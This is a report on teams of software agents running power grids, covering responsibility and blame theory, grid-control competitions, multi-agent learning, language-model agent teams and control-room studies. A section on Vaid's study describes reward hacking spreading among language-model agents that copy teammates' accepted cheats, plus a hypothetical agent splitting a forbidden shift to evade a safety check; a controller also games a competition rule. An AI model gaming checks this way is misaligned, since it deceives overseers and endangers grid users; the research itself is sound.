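If the agents drop the goal, the joint work ends, but if they drop only the plan, they usually reschedule or look for another one. Either way, the agent that found the problem has to try to inform every other member and give its reason. If the battery overheats after eight minutes, its agent must tell both the manager that awarded the contract and the wind farm's agent, so that the wind farm can cut another 12 MW while there is still time. *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity* argues that groups need such rules because collaborators share decisions and have to coordinate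 changes to their plans, whereas a single agent controls every change to its own plan.

Jennings argued that the model suits people as well as programs. An operator who joins the plan would then be entitled to hear about the battery, and would have to tell the agents before abandoning a switching step they were counting on.

A real network cannot fully meet the strict theory's requirement of mutual belief, in which each agent believes something, believes that the others believe it, and so on without end. If messages can get lost, a finite exchange never fully establishes mutual belief, because the sender of the last message cannot be sure that it arrived. Jennings's program used ordinary rules and messages instead, and he admitted that the gap between theory and program was "quite large".

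### What the experiments found

Jennings tested the model in a simulation with the three diagnosis agents, whose job took 68 processing cycles if nothing went wrong. He compared three kinds of team. The responsible team followed the model. The informal team made no joint plan, but its agents passed on data they had listed as useful to one another. The selfish team made a joint plan, but an agent that found a problem stopped work without telling the others.

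He measured wasted effort as the number of cycles an agent kept working after an event had made its work pointless. He varied the chance of such an event from 0 to 100 per cent, randomised its cause and timing, and averaged the results over 100 runs. The responsible team wasted clearly less effort than the others, and the gap grew as these events became more likely. The informal team came second.

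The informal team did as well as the responsible one when the problem was visible in data its agents already exchanged, such as a fault that cleared by itself. It did badly when the problem was internal to one agent. For example, when the diagnosis agent had too few alarms to finish, the monitoring agent would have continued forever, so Jennings stopped it after 80 cycles. In another test, urgent tasks kept interrupting the joint work. The responsible agents reported their delays and their teammates did other jobs in the meantime, while members of the informal team just waited.

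The responsible team's main drawback was a slow start. With a message delay of one cycle, it began work at cycle 19, whereas the informal team's monitoring agent began at cycle 7 and the other two agents followed one message later. With a delay of 15 cycles, the responsible team began at cycle 131, while the informal team's monitoring agent still began at cycle 7. Each extra cycle of message delay set the responsible team's start back by eight cycles, because its agents agreed on members, tasks and times in a long series of messages. Processing power mattered less. The responsible team needed noticeably more of it only when each agent could apply fewer than five rules per cycle.

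*Using joint responsibility to coordinate collaborative problem solving in dynamic environments* (Jennings and Mamdani, 1999) suggests a faster protocol for urgent work, with the same rules of conduct. On a grid, engineers could agree on teams and standard plans in advance, leaving the agents to settle only the amounts and times.

The comparison favours the model in some ways. The selfish team differed from the responsible one only in that its agents didn't tell the others when they recognised a problem, so it was almost bound to waste more. All the test problems came from the model's own list of grounds for giving up, and the 80-cycle limit determined part of the informal team's waste. Jennings also measured wasted computing, not overloads. The experiments are good evidence that telling the others about a problem saves effort when some agent can recognise it.

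They are much weaker evidence about problems that no agent recognises. When two agents overload a shared line because each checked only its own shift, neither has a reason to drop its plan, since each plan achieves the relief its agent wanted. Both agents can therefore do their duty and still overload the line, and the model counts the overload as a failure only if the shared goal includes keeping every line within its limits.

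### How much each agent's act mattered

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern propose a way to measure an agent's part in causing an outcome. They start with an election. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, any one of the six voters who backed the winner could have changed the result. If the candidate wins 11 to 0, no single voter could have changed it, yet the eleven votes together clearly caused the victory.

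Their solution is to count how many other things would have to change before the act became decisive. If the smallest such number is k, then

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

An act that did not cause the outcome scores 0. In the 6–5 election, each of the winner's voters scores 1. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each voter scores 1/6.

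The full definition also excludes an act if another event produced the outcome first. Suppose a relay opens a line a moment before an agent's command to open it arrives. The command would have opened the line if the relay had not, but it did not cause this outage, so it scores 0.

The shared line is rated for 100 MW and already carries 60 MW. If two agents each shift 30 MW onto it, the load reaches 120 MW. Removing either shift would leave 90 MW, so each agent is decisive and scores 1. With three agents, the load reaches 150 MW, and removing one shift still leaves 120 MW. One other agent would have to hold back for any given agent's shift to be decisive, so k = 1 and each agent scores 1/2. With n agents, n − 2 others would have to hold back, so each agent scores 1/(n − 1), or 1/9 in a team of ten.

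The two agents' scores add up to 2 and the ten agents' to about 1.1, so the scores are not shares of a whole and are unsuitable for splitting a repair bill.

### Does responsibility thin out in a larger team?

An agent can lower its "degree of responsibility" under the formula by joining a larger group, but Chockler and Halpern write that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. A low score means only that stopping this one agent would not have prevented the outcome. Engineers want low scores when the outcome is good. If the grid stays up and no component scores close to 1, the grid could have survived the loss of any one of them.

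The score also depends on how the harm is described. Ten shifts load the line with 360 MW, compared with 120 MW from two. Each of the ten agents scores 1/9 for the outcome "the line exceeded 100 MW" but 1 for "the line exceeded 330 MW", because any one of them could have prevented the second outcome by holding back. Every agent made the overload larger, and a larger overload leaves people less time to act, so its size matters at least as much as whether one occurred.

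Responsibility is also hard to divide when agents contribute unequally. If the line has 40 MW available and one agent moves 90 MW onto it while another moves 45, either shift alone would overload it, so both agents score 1/2. Chockler and Halpern suggest weighting the acts, and weighting by megawatts gives 2/3 and 1/3. But if the shifts are 35 and 10 MW, cancelling either one would prevent the overload, so both agents score 1 even with weights. Chockler and Halpern also note that American tort law often does not reduce one wrongdoer's responsibility because another caused the harm too.

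Their measure of blame takes account of what an agent could have known. It is the degree of responsibility an agent should expect, averaged over the situations it considers possible before it acts:

degree of blame = sum over situations of (probability × degree of responsibility)

In Chockler and Halpern's example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and he dies. One rifle has a live bullet and the other nine have blanks, but none of the marksmen knows which rifle has the bullet. The marksman who fired it has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. If each marksman thought the bullet was equally likely to be in any of the rifles, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

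For the shared line, an agent's degree of blame first rises and then falls as the team grows. Suppose an agent is about to move 30 MW, and each of the other agents has an independent 10 per cent chance of doing the same at that moment. With one other agent, the degree of blame is 0.1. With nine others it is 0.49, because a collision is much more likely. It falls again only in very large teams, to about 0.11 with 99 others. A designer who adds agents without a way to reserve capacity therefore makes each unchecked shift more blameworthy at the team sizes a grid company is likely to try first.

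Chockler and Halpern also distinguish between what someone knew and what they should have known. A doctor who has never heard of a drug's side effect is not to blame given what she knew, but may be very much to blame given what was in the medical literature. An agent has only the information its designers arranged for it to have. If the line had a reservation account and the agent never consulted it, the fault lies in the design.

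*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement that accounts for what is normal, since people tend to pick out unusual events as causes. If one agent reserved its 30 MW and the other skipped the reservation, both still score 1 on the original measure, but most people would call the skipped reservation the cause.

Assigning responsibility raises further problems when agents act one after another. Suppose one agent moves 30 MW onto the line, and a minute later another agent reads a load of 90 MW and adds its own 30. Both get a responsibility score of 1, although only the later agent had data showing that its move would overload the line. Now suppose a third agent was waiting to use any free capacity, and would have moved 30 MW itself if the first agent hadn't, so the line would have gone over its limit anyway. The first agent's move counts as decisive only if the investigator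 assumes the waiting agent would have done nothing. The investigator has to choose whether to assume this, and either choice is defensible. More recent work on planning distinguishes between causing an outcome, failing to prevent it and contributing to it with others, and lets agents estimate their responsibility before they act.

### Who has to answer for it

Duties and causal scores don't settle who must answer to the public after a blackout. Suppose a storm damages a line and engineers cut its rating from 400 MW to 100 MW, but one of them forgets to enter the new rating in the database that the agents and the control room share. The line is carrying 60 MW when ten agents, trying to relieve another part of the grid, negotiate a plan in which each moves another 30 MW onto the line. An operator with three minutes to decide sees a predicted load of 360 MW against the old rating of 400 MW and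 approves the plan. The overloaded line sags into a tree and trips.

Each agent has a degree of responsibility of 1/9 for the overload. The operator has a degree of 1, but only because the whole plan needed the operator's approval, so a refusal would have stopped all ten shifts at once. The engineer who left the old rating in place also has a degree of 1. The operator's degree of blame is close to zero, since everything on the screen showed a safe plan.

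In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson used the term "problem of many hands" for cases in which so many people contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. In this case, the engineer forgot an entry, the supplier's agents did not check how old the rating was, a manager allowed three minutes for approvals, and the operator approved. Each could blame the others and be partly right.

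The "responsibility gap", which the philosopher Andreas Matthias described in 2004, is more troubling. People are usually held responsible for what they could foresee and control. If a machine learns its behaviour, its makers may be unable to predict it and its users unable to control it, so nobody meets those conditions. The outdated rating leaves no gap, because keeping the database correct was somebody's job. A gap would be more plausible if the database were right and ten learning agents had settled on a harmful combination of shifts that never came up in testing. Even then, somebody chose to connect agents whose joint behaviour nobody could predict, and could have foreseen that something unexpected might happen, though not what. That narrows the gap considerably, but it may still seem harsh to hold a person fully responsible for an outcome that no test would have revealed.

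Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that responsibility for an accident in a highly automated system may wrongly fall on a human who had only limited control over what the system did. She studied several well-known accidents in such systems, including the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of an Air France airliner in 2009, along with the press coverage of them. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver, but the moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to a summary of her argument from EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers working in industry.

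The approving operator fits this description closely. One name appears in the log next to "approved", and it is easier to report than a missing database entry and ten exchanges of messages. *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*, a summary from the University of Miami School of Law, adds that talk of keeping a "human in the loop" suggests that human judgement can always override the automation. This operator could have refused but had no reason to, whereas one who ignored a clear warning would deserve blame. Elish's cases show that misplaced blame happens and how the story around it forms, but they cannot show how often it happens because she chose famous accidents.

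### Three replies, tested on the approving operator

One response is to assign duties before anything goes wrong. The grid company could make one engineer responsible for ratings, require the supplier's agents to reject data older than a set limit, and give the operator a short list of checks. The operator would then be responsible only for those checks, and only if three minutes were enough to do them. This handles the outdated rating well, but it works less well for failures that no single part causes, such as a price step that works with two plants but fails with three. Someone also has to be responsible for testing the team as a whole and have the power to keep it switched off. Joint Responsibility would help here by requiring agents to report when the reasons for a plan no longer hold, even after the operator has approved it.

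Others would hold the group itself responsible. *The Samaritan's Curse* (Basu, 2020) uses a game to examine how moral individuals can form a group that behaves immorally. This is a reason to take the view seriously, since inspecting each member's motives may miss what is wrong. Similarly, each of the ten agents followed its rules, and the plan was still dangerous. But if the blame falls on a team of programs, nobody pays for the damage or apologises. Engineers can repair the system by retraining the agents or switching them off, but that doesn't make anyone answer for the failure. On a power grid, collective responsibility makes more sense for a company, because it can explain its decisions, own money and change its own procedures.

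The remaining proposal is to keep the grid company responsible however many agents take part, because it chose the agents, set their authority levels, decided how much time operators get for each approval and holds the logs. In the ten-agent case, customers would not have to work out which program or employee failed before getting an answer. The company could then find the missing entry and correct the process that caused the gap. The law may assign responsibility differently.

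This seems the strongest of the three, but it depends on the other two. A company that answers in public may still discipline the operator in private, unless it has written down beforehand what an approval commits the operator to. It also cannot answer properly for agents it cannot inspect, so it needs the right to see a supplier's test records and message logs. If four of the ten agents belong to the neighboring grid company, each company has an interest in blaming the other. They would have to agree, before the agents first exchange a message, which of them answers for a joint plan.

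## What simulations show about agent teams running a grid

A grid company responsible for its agents needs to know how they behave before it connects them, and it cannot let them practise on a live grid. Much of the evidence therefore comes from simulators. Researchers put a program in charge of an artificial grid, disconnect lines without warning and measure how long the program keeps the power on.

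### How a simulated test works

Many of these tests run on Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from the French company RTE. Since 2019, RTE has also run a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, which have used Grid2Op since 2020. According to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025), the competitions did much to speed up work on learning agents because they gave everyone the same problem to solve.

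Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026) entered the 2026 edition and describe it in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*. Its grid has 118 substations, 186 lines and 62 generators. Each scenario covers one week in five-minute steps, with artificial demand, renewable output and planned outages. A small program called the "opponent" stands in for storms and equipment failures by disconnecting lines without warning. It picks from 22 lines in three regions, more often heavily loaded ones, and keeps them out of service for two hours on average.

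At each step the controller may rearrange one substation and switch one line in each region. It may also change the output of power stations, curtail renewables and use batteries. It can first test an action on a simulated copy of the grid in its forecast state. A line that stays overloaded for more than three steps disconnects, and a line above twice its limit disconnects at once. If the power flow equations no longer have a solution, the simulator records a failure and ends the simulated week early.

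In the windy district, the lightning strike would put the south line at 120 per cent of its rating, and the agents would have about fifteen minutes to relieve it. If they stopped one step too early and left the grid unable to survive the loss of that line, the simulator would still score their plan as highly as a safe one, unless the opponent struck that line next.

The 2026 score is based 80 per cent on operating cost, including the cost of a blackout, and 20 per cent on the use of renewable energy. Researchers also need a baseline to interpret results, and the simplest is a program that never acts. That program completed 152 of 764 practice weeks, so an agent that completes a fifth of its weeks is no better than one that does nothing.

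The early editions were much easier. The first competition used a grid of 14 substations, allowed only switching and scored the spare capacity on the lines, according to *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019). *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) describes how the leading methods then moved from "model-free" learning, which doesn't use a model of the grid to plan ahead, to staged training and tree search, in which a program explores sequences of future actions. Even after the larger 2020 competitions, the organisers wrote in *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021) that they were aiming for assistants for operators, not a fully autonomous system.

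### A leading entry that does not learn

Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller was among the five top-ranked entries in 2026 and completed 189 of the 208 weeks in the final test. It chooses actions by simulating them, without a learned decision rule. When a line comes under strain, it collects candidate actions from a library of 907 substation settings, from quick linear estimates and from an optimiser. It simulates each candidate ten minutes ahead and keeps the best. Then it goes through the other regions and adds each one's best action only if the simulated combination is better than the actions already chosen.

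That last step prevents two agents from approving separate shifts that together overload a line. It works because one program tests the combination, which makes the system a central planner rather than an agent team. The system is also fast, with 99 per cent of its decisions taking less than 0.77 seconds.

To find out which parts mattered, the researchers removed one at a time and repeated the 764 practice weeks:

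| Controller | Weeks completed |
|---|---|
| Full controller | 706 |
| Without its own program for adjusting output | 682 |
| Without opening lines to deter attacks | 679 |
| Without the ready-made optimiser | 631 |
| Doing nothing | 152 |
| Only reconnecting lines | 92 |
| Ready-made optimiser alone | 70 |

The ready-made optimiser is the most valuable part listed here, but using it alone works worse than taking no action. It uses simplified equations, and most of its failures came from setting changes in output that the power stations could not deliver. In the full controller, a simulation checks the optimiser's proposed actions before they are carried out.

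More surprisingly, reconnecting lines was worse than leaving them alone. This is because, under the competition's rules, the opponent cancels an attack on a region if any of the lines it could attack there is already out of service. Reconnecting a line therefore exposes the region again, and the program that did so suffered 3,513 attacks, compared with 1,226 for the one that did nothing. The full controller exploits the same rule by keeping one line disconnected in each region, which cut attacks from 2,378 to 62.

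Lightning can strike a region even when one of its lines is already open, and on a real grid the open line would reduce spare capacity. Krame Kadurha and colleagues acknowledge this. Opening lines also explains only a small part of their result, since the controller still completed 679 weeks when it stopped doing so. But it shows how a controller can raise its score by doing something that no grid company would want.

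The researchers had tried machine learning in earlier versions. A model that suggested extra actions brought no detectable improvement. Another model, which ranked candidate actions, only matched a hand-written formula, and a policy that chose actions directly performed worse after training than before. The researchers tested only particular models, so they do not conclude that learning cannot work. Still, a team of learning agents now has to outperform simulation and optimisation, and few studies make that comparison.

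The controller failed in 19 of the 208 final weeks, or about one in eleven. The organisers made these weeks hard on purpose, so the failure rate is not an estimate of how often the controller would black out a real grid.

### Warning an operator on a limited budget

An agent that fails one week in eleven would be more useful if it could warn operators before it failed. The 2021 competition tested whether agents could do this by having them run about a third of the 118-substation grid for 24 separate weeks and send alarms to an imaginary operator (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021, *Learning to run a power network with trust*).

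Each alarm had to name one of three areas and used one unit of the operator's attention. This attention budget refilled at 1.5 units a day up to a maximum of 3, so an agent that raised the alarm at every overload soon had none left. An alarm counted if it came between ten minutes and an hour before the collapse, and 35 minutes was ideal. An agent scored 100 points for completing the week and lost 200 if the grid collapsed without a valid alarm. Alarms made up 30 per cent of the total score, and operating cost made up the rest.

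The two best agents each completed 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner gave a valid alarm before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four of its eight. Only one of the winner's alarms earned full marks for both time and place. In its other three failures, the winner raised the alarm ten minutes before the collapse, which was too late to count. Late alarms often followed an attack on a high-voltage line, which left little time to foresee the collapse.

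The winner sent an average of 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over the weeks it ran, of which five were useful warnings. Some of the other alarms may have been about problems the agent then solved by itself, but an operator would have had to look into all of them.

Marot and colleagues also tried a simple alarm rule with two different agents on 24 month-long scenarios. Neither agent completed any of the scenarios. The rule raised an alarm when one line was out of service and another was overloaded. It gave a valid warning in 14 scenarios for an agent that did nothing, but in only 10 for a capable agent that searched for remedies. A better rule, which also simulated the loss of each line the opponent might attack, raised these figures to 21 and 13.

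The capable agent recovered from many of the situations that triggered the rule's alarms, and its later failures had less obvious causes. If this holds more generally, better agents will fail less often but with less warning.

### Teams that learn together

In these competitions, a single program controlled the whole grid. Multi-agent reinforcement learning instead trains several agents together, each controlling its own part of the grid, so the designers have to decide what to reward.

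Suppose, for example, that two solar installations, A and B, share a cable, and each has an agent that helps control the voltage. The voltage is too high at the far end, where B is. Both could lower it by absorbing reactive power, though this would slightly reduce their output. If each agent's reward depends only on its own voltage and output, A learns to do nothing because its own voltage is fine, and B may be unable to solve the problem alone. A shared reward for the whole cable gives A a reason to help. But because both agents then receive the same reward, neither can tell from it whose action improved the voltage, and this gets harder as more agents are added.

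A common approach is to train the agents centrally and have them act locally. During training, a component called a critic receives data from the whole grid and estimates how well the team is doing, and each agent uses that estimate to adjust its policy. Once deployed, the agents run without the critic, and each acts on its own measurements. They have to learn beforehand how to coordinate, whereas agents that coordinate through prices work out a plan when they need one.

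Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026), in *MARL2GRID-TR*, built a set of tests for such teams on top of Grid2Op, working with grid companies. They divided each grid into areas with many internal connections and few external ones, and assigned an agent to each. In the switching tasks, the team's shared reward favours survival and penalises overloads and costs. The researchers compared the team with a single agent that sees everything, using two closely related learning methods, MAPPO for the team and PPO for the single agent. On two years of test data, the average share of each scenario that they survived was:

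| Task | Doing nothing | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching, 14 substations | 18% | 38% | 79% |
| Adjusting output, 118 substations | 29% | 67% | 58% |

On the small grid, the team did far better than the single agent at switching, perhaps because each agent had fewer actions to search through. The single agent did better at adjusting output on the large grid, but it needed about ten million training steps to get there and was still behind the team after three million. The team in this task was partly a hierarchy. Local agents curtailed renewables and ran the batteries, while one agent with a view of the whole grid set the output of the other power stations.

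Other ways of training a team did worse than doing nothing. Teams trained with QPLEX survived only 4 per cent of the time in switching tasks on the small grid, and those trained with MASAC survived 25 per cent of the time when adjusting output on the large one. Small design choices also affected survival. On the small grid, the team survived about 84 per cent of the time during training, but only about 20 per cent when the researchers added a rule that agents stay idle, as a sensible operator would, while every line is comfortably within its limits. Marchesini and colleagues think the rule left the agents too few chances to practise coordinated moves.

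No team learned to handle switching on the 118-substation grid, and a single agent had already failed at it in earlier work. One reason is the number of choices. A substation with n connected lines, plants and consumers, and two busbars to attach them to, has

2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1

possible rearrangements. That is 63 for seven connections but 65,535 for seventeen. In addition, an action that relieves an agent's own area often overloads a distant line, and the penalty may arrive long after the action that caused it.

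The results were worse when Marchesini and colleagues trained agents under explicit safety limits on the 14-substation grid. With limits against cutting supply or splitting the grid, the team's survival fell to 19 per cent and the single agent's to 4 per cent. With a limit on line overloads, the figures were 4 and 1 per cent. The agents made some progress towards meeting the limits, but could not meet them while keeping the grid running.

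The 79 per cent figure is therefore evidence that a team of learning agents can beat a single learning agent on a small grid. The comparison included no controller that searches and simulates, so it does not show whether a team can beat the best central method.

A blog post, *Multi-Agent System Improved from L2RPN2023 Challenge Victory*, comes closer to testing coordination by itself. It compares three versions of one controller on 208 weeks from the 2023 competition. All three use a learned model to suggest actions and a simulator to check them. They differ in how the zones of the grid work together:

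| Arrangement | Weeks completed | Total run time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Zones act independently | 135 | 14,986 |
| Zones coordinate by priority | 150 | 17,219 |
| One agent for the whole grid | 149 | 17,349 |

The independent zones were slightly faster but failed to complete 15 weeks that the coordinated version completed, quite possibly because zones that check their actions separately can interfere with each other. The coordinated team matched the single agent but did not meaningfully outperform it. This result gives a company that can run its whole grid with one program little reason to divide the grid into zones.

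All these agents were tested on the grid they had trained on, in weeks they had not seen. Real grids change whenever a company builds a line or closes a power station, and an agent trained on the old layout may not suit the new one. The way designers describe the grid to an agent also affects its performance. *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control* (2026) varied only this description on the 14-substation grid, keeping the actions and the amount of training constant. A compact map of substations led to better survival in unseen scenarios than more detailed physical descriptions.

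Researchers can study similar problems on railways with Flatland, a train-routing simulator. The European project AI4REALNET announced 2026 contests in Flatland, Grid2Op and the air traffic simulator BlueSky in its call for participants, *AI Competitions*. An agent can hold a train at a signal while the others work out who goes first, but power flows can't be held this way, so success with trains would not carry over directly to a grid.

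### Teams of language-model agents

Agents built on language models need no training on a particular grid. Their designers describe its state, the available tools and the rules in text. Zhang, Saber and colleagues (2025), in *Grid-Agent*, built a team of this kind with five members, which divide the work by task instead of by area:

1. The topology agent reads the grid data and lists every voltage outside its limits, every overloaded line and every node that has lost its connection.
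2. The planner writes a list of commands to fix them. Its instructions tell it to prefer switching, then batteries, and to cut consumption last.
3. The executor runs the commands in a sandbox, which is a copy of the grid in a power flow simulator. It rejects commands that would make the simulation fail.
4. The validator recalculates the whole copy. It accepts the plan if the problems have gone and no new ones have appeared. If the plan has not helped, it rolls the copy back to its earlier state and the planner tries again.
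5. The summariser explains the solution in plain language and stores the case for later training.

Zhang and colleagues tested six language models as the planner in seven scenarios on three small grids, the largest with 69 nodes. The hardest scenario begins with 29 simultaneous violations. GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved every case, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite solved 63 per cent and GPT-4.1-nano 44 per cent. The weakest model hardly ever cut consumption, even though some cases may have required it. The fastest model took under 6 seconds on average, while the two largest took more than 16.

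These results show that planning, testing and retrying can work on small problems, even with older models. They are weaker evidence about running a grid. Each scenario is a single frozen moment, so the simulation cannot show whether a plan would cause trouble an hour later. The validator checks only whether the plan breaks limits now and does not apply the N-1 rule, so it would have approved the windy district's plan. The planner can also place batteries at any node it chooses, which no operator can do in sixteen seconds. Finally, a real grid company cannot undo a power cut the way the validator can restore a sandbox.

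Zhang and colleagues compared the models with one another and left a comparison with conventional optimisers to future work. An optimiser might well have solved the same cases on grids this small.

GridMind, from the US government's Argonne National Laboratory, is more of an assistant. The laboratory's article *GridMind* describes one agent that schedules power production and another that uses weather forecasts to simulate hurricanes and find where equipment might fail. Language models coordinate the agents and talk with the operator, but established engineering software produces all the numbers. The researchers tested GridMind on standard grid models with several language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. The laboratory reports consistently correct results but gives no success rates, so the results are hard to compare with Grid-Agent's.

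### How cheating can spread through a team

Grid-Agent relies on its validator, but an automatic check can be wrong, and agents that read one another's work may learn from flawed work that it approves. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this problem in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents.

The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. Their instructions forbade them to tailor code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if a task was impossible. An agent cheated if it wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test wanted. In the team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' earlier code, which in most cases labelled each piece as accepted or rejected. These are the main results for one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-luna, from several of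 the experiments:

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Record shows only honest work | 4% |
| Record shows a teammate's cheat as accepted | 94% |
| Record shows a cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

The reviewer in the last row rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents who then saw them still cheated. In the first round, when the record was empty and there was no example to copy, 33 per cent of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

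Warnings reduced cheating if they came early. When the record showed one agent cheating but did not label the cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest teammate reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Once the record labelled the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning.

Vaid also placed one cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over four rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the others. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem.

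Models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a cheat had been accepted.

Something similar could happen on a grid. Suppose the program that approves shifts uses a line rating that is too low and rejects every sound plan. One agent finds it can split a forbidden 30 MW shift into three 10 MW requests, each small enough to pass without a full check. The shared log marks them as accepted, and other agents read it before making their own requests. If splitting a shift this way overloads a line, the meters show it within seconds. But if it bypasses the N-1 check, every reading stays normal until another line fails, and by then the whole team may be doing it.

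Still, Vaid's evidence applies to grids only indirectly. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments he planted the first cheat himself. Agents that solve equations or follow a trained policy do not read their teammates' work for ideas, so the result applies mainly to language models that share a record. It is a strong reason to test those models as a team, with a realistic log that includes bad plans, because a model that follows the rules when working alone may break them when working with others. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

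### What a simulator leaves out

Grid2Op calculates the grid's steady state at five-minute intervals. Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge that it omits fast changes between these calculations and the detailed behaviour of protection relays and of the inverters that connect solar panels and batteries. The fastest phase of the 2003 cascade would fit inside a single step. Grid2Op does disconnect overloaded lines, but by a fixed rule, so an agent would not have trained with a relay that also reacts to low voltage, as the one on the Sammis–Star line did.

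The opponent also causes only the failures that its designers thought of. It can disconnect any of 22 lines, but it cannot leave an old rating in a database or freeze the measurements on an operator's screen. AI4REALNET has widened the range of failures. Its evaluation plan has 12 scenarios and 62 indicators, and includes programs that simulate cyberattacks and failures, according to a project summary on CORDIS, the European Union's research results site. These tests will reveal more weaknesses, but only to failures that someone has thought of.

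A test can miss rare failures even when the simulator can represent them. Suppose a controller completed all 208 weeks of a test without a failure. By a standard statistical rule, the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate would be about 3/208, or 1.4 per cent a week. Even if the simulated weeks were exactly like real ones, the test could not rule out an average of one failure about every 69 weeks.

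The messages agents receive in simulations are also usually more accurate and timely than they would be on a real grid. In MARL2GRID-TR, all the agents act in the same step, and the measurements they receive are exact and up to date. Alkhraijah and colleagues' experiments with broken links showed that old data can lead agents to agree on a poor plan without noticing, so a benchmark with perfect data probably overstates how well a team would perform. Researchers could add delays and losses to these tests fairly easily. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026), a survey covering power grids, vehicles, computing centres and communication networks, also warns that small errors can grow as they pass from agent to agent. The survey found gaps between benchmarks and the demands of real operation in all four fields.

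People are the hardest part to simulate. The 2021 competition represented the operator as a number between 0 and 3 that fell with each alarm and recovered over time. A real operator may distrust the fourth false alarm of the week, or may already be busy with the problem the agent is reporting. In the competition, a timely alarm earned points, but nobody acted on it and the grid collapsed anyway. Trials with real operators would be needed to find out whether 35 minutes' warning and the name of an area would have been enough to save the grid.

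## What studies with human operators show about working with agents

*Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025) describes the work of eight operators, observed during two half-shifts in a control room of TenneT, the company that runs the Dutch transmission grid. New forecasts arrived only every one to three hours and never explained why a problem would occur. The operators checked the software's results against other data before acting, because they were responsible for the outcome, and Koster found that this took a great deal of time and attention. During the observation, an overload appeared that no forecast had predicted. A senior operator quickly isolated part of the grid to reroute the power, which relieved the overload but put the grid at greater risk for a while. The operator then had to search several separate systems to find the cause.

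An agent team could find the remedy for such an overload, but an operator responsible for the result would still want to check it. Studies with operators can measure how long that check takes and how well people do it.

### Three working patterns from TenneT

Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, used two sessions at TenneT, in which operators explained their reasoning aloud, to design new ways of working with an optimiser. As an event approaches, the forecast becomes more certain but the time to act on it gets shorter. They therefore propose a different pattern for each time frame:

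- In real time, after an unplanned outage, the operator restricts the search to one region and to less than five minutes of computing. The program looks for plans that would also survive the next loss, and the operator picks one.
- On the same day, the operator fixes the arrangement of one substation, asks for a new calculation, and repeats this for the congestion that remains. The result is a series of steps that can be added as the forecast becomes clearer. The program keeps testing them against new forecasts and warns the operator if they stop being enough.
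- A day ahead, the operator picks two forecasts that disagree and has the program test the remedies for each against the other.

The observations show how operators work now, though they come from only two half-shifts. The patterns are design proposals. Experts and software developers reviewed Koster's final design, but operators did not, partly because the control room was short of staff. It is still unknown whether operators would make better decisions with this design. It also pairs an operator with only one optimiser, so it does not deal with disagreements between agents.

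This work received funding from AI4REALNET, the European project on power, rail and air traffic. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a report on the project's year to September 2025, describes plans to measure operators' workload, trust and experience in all three industries, but the results it gives are about software, such as a program that lets people steer how it divides up airspace. In a literature review, *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*, Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta conclude that the wider field also still lacks coherent ways to design operators' interactions with these systems and validate them with users.

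### Six ways to share a decision

Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that operators need to understand four things: the network, the assistant's abilities and limits, their own strengths and weaknesses, and how their decisions interact with their colleagues'. How much of this they need at a given moment depends on how they share the decision with the agents. For an overload that a line can withstand for twenty minutes, the demands are roughly these:

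| Way of sharing | What the operator must know | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| One recommendation | Whether the remedy works, and what the agent may have missed | A few minutes, or more if it looks wrong |
| Several options, with evidence for and against each | How to weigh cost, risk and the amount of switching | Often too long here, so better for planning hours ahead |
| Approval | Whether the plan is safe on current data | A few minutes, during which nothing happens |
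| Veto | Which plans are pending and when each one starts | No more than the notice period |
| Limits set in advance | What all the agents together could do within the limits | Hours of study beforehand, none during the event |
| Emergency handover | The state of the grid, and what the agents have done and are still doing | Whatever is left of the twenty minutes |

TenneT's GridOptions tool gives operators several options instead of a single recommendation. Its designers expect this to reduce both blind acceptance and blind rejection, because operators have to compare the options rather than answer yes or no. This is plausible, but the designers' test with operators did not compare the two approaches.

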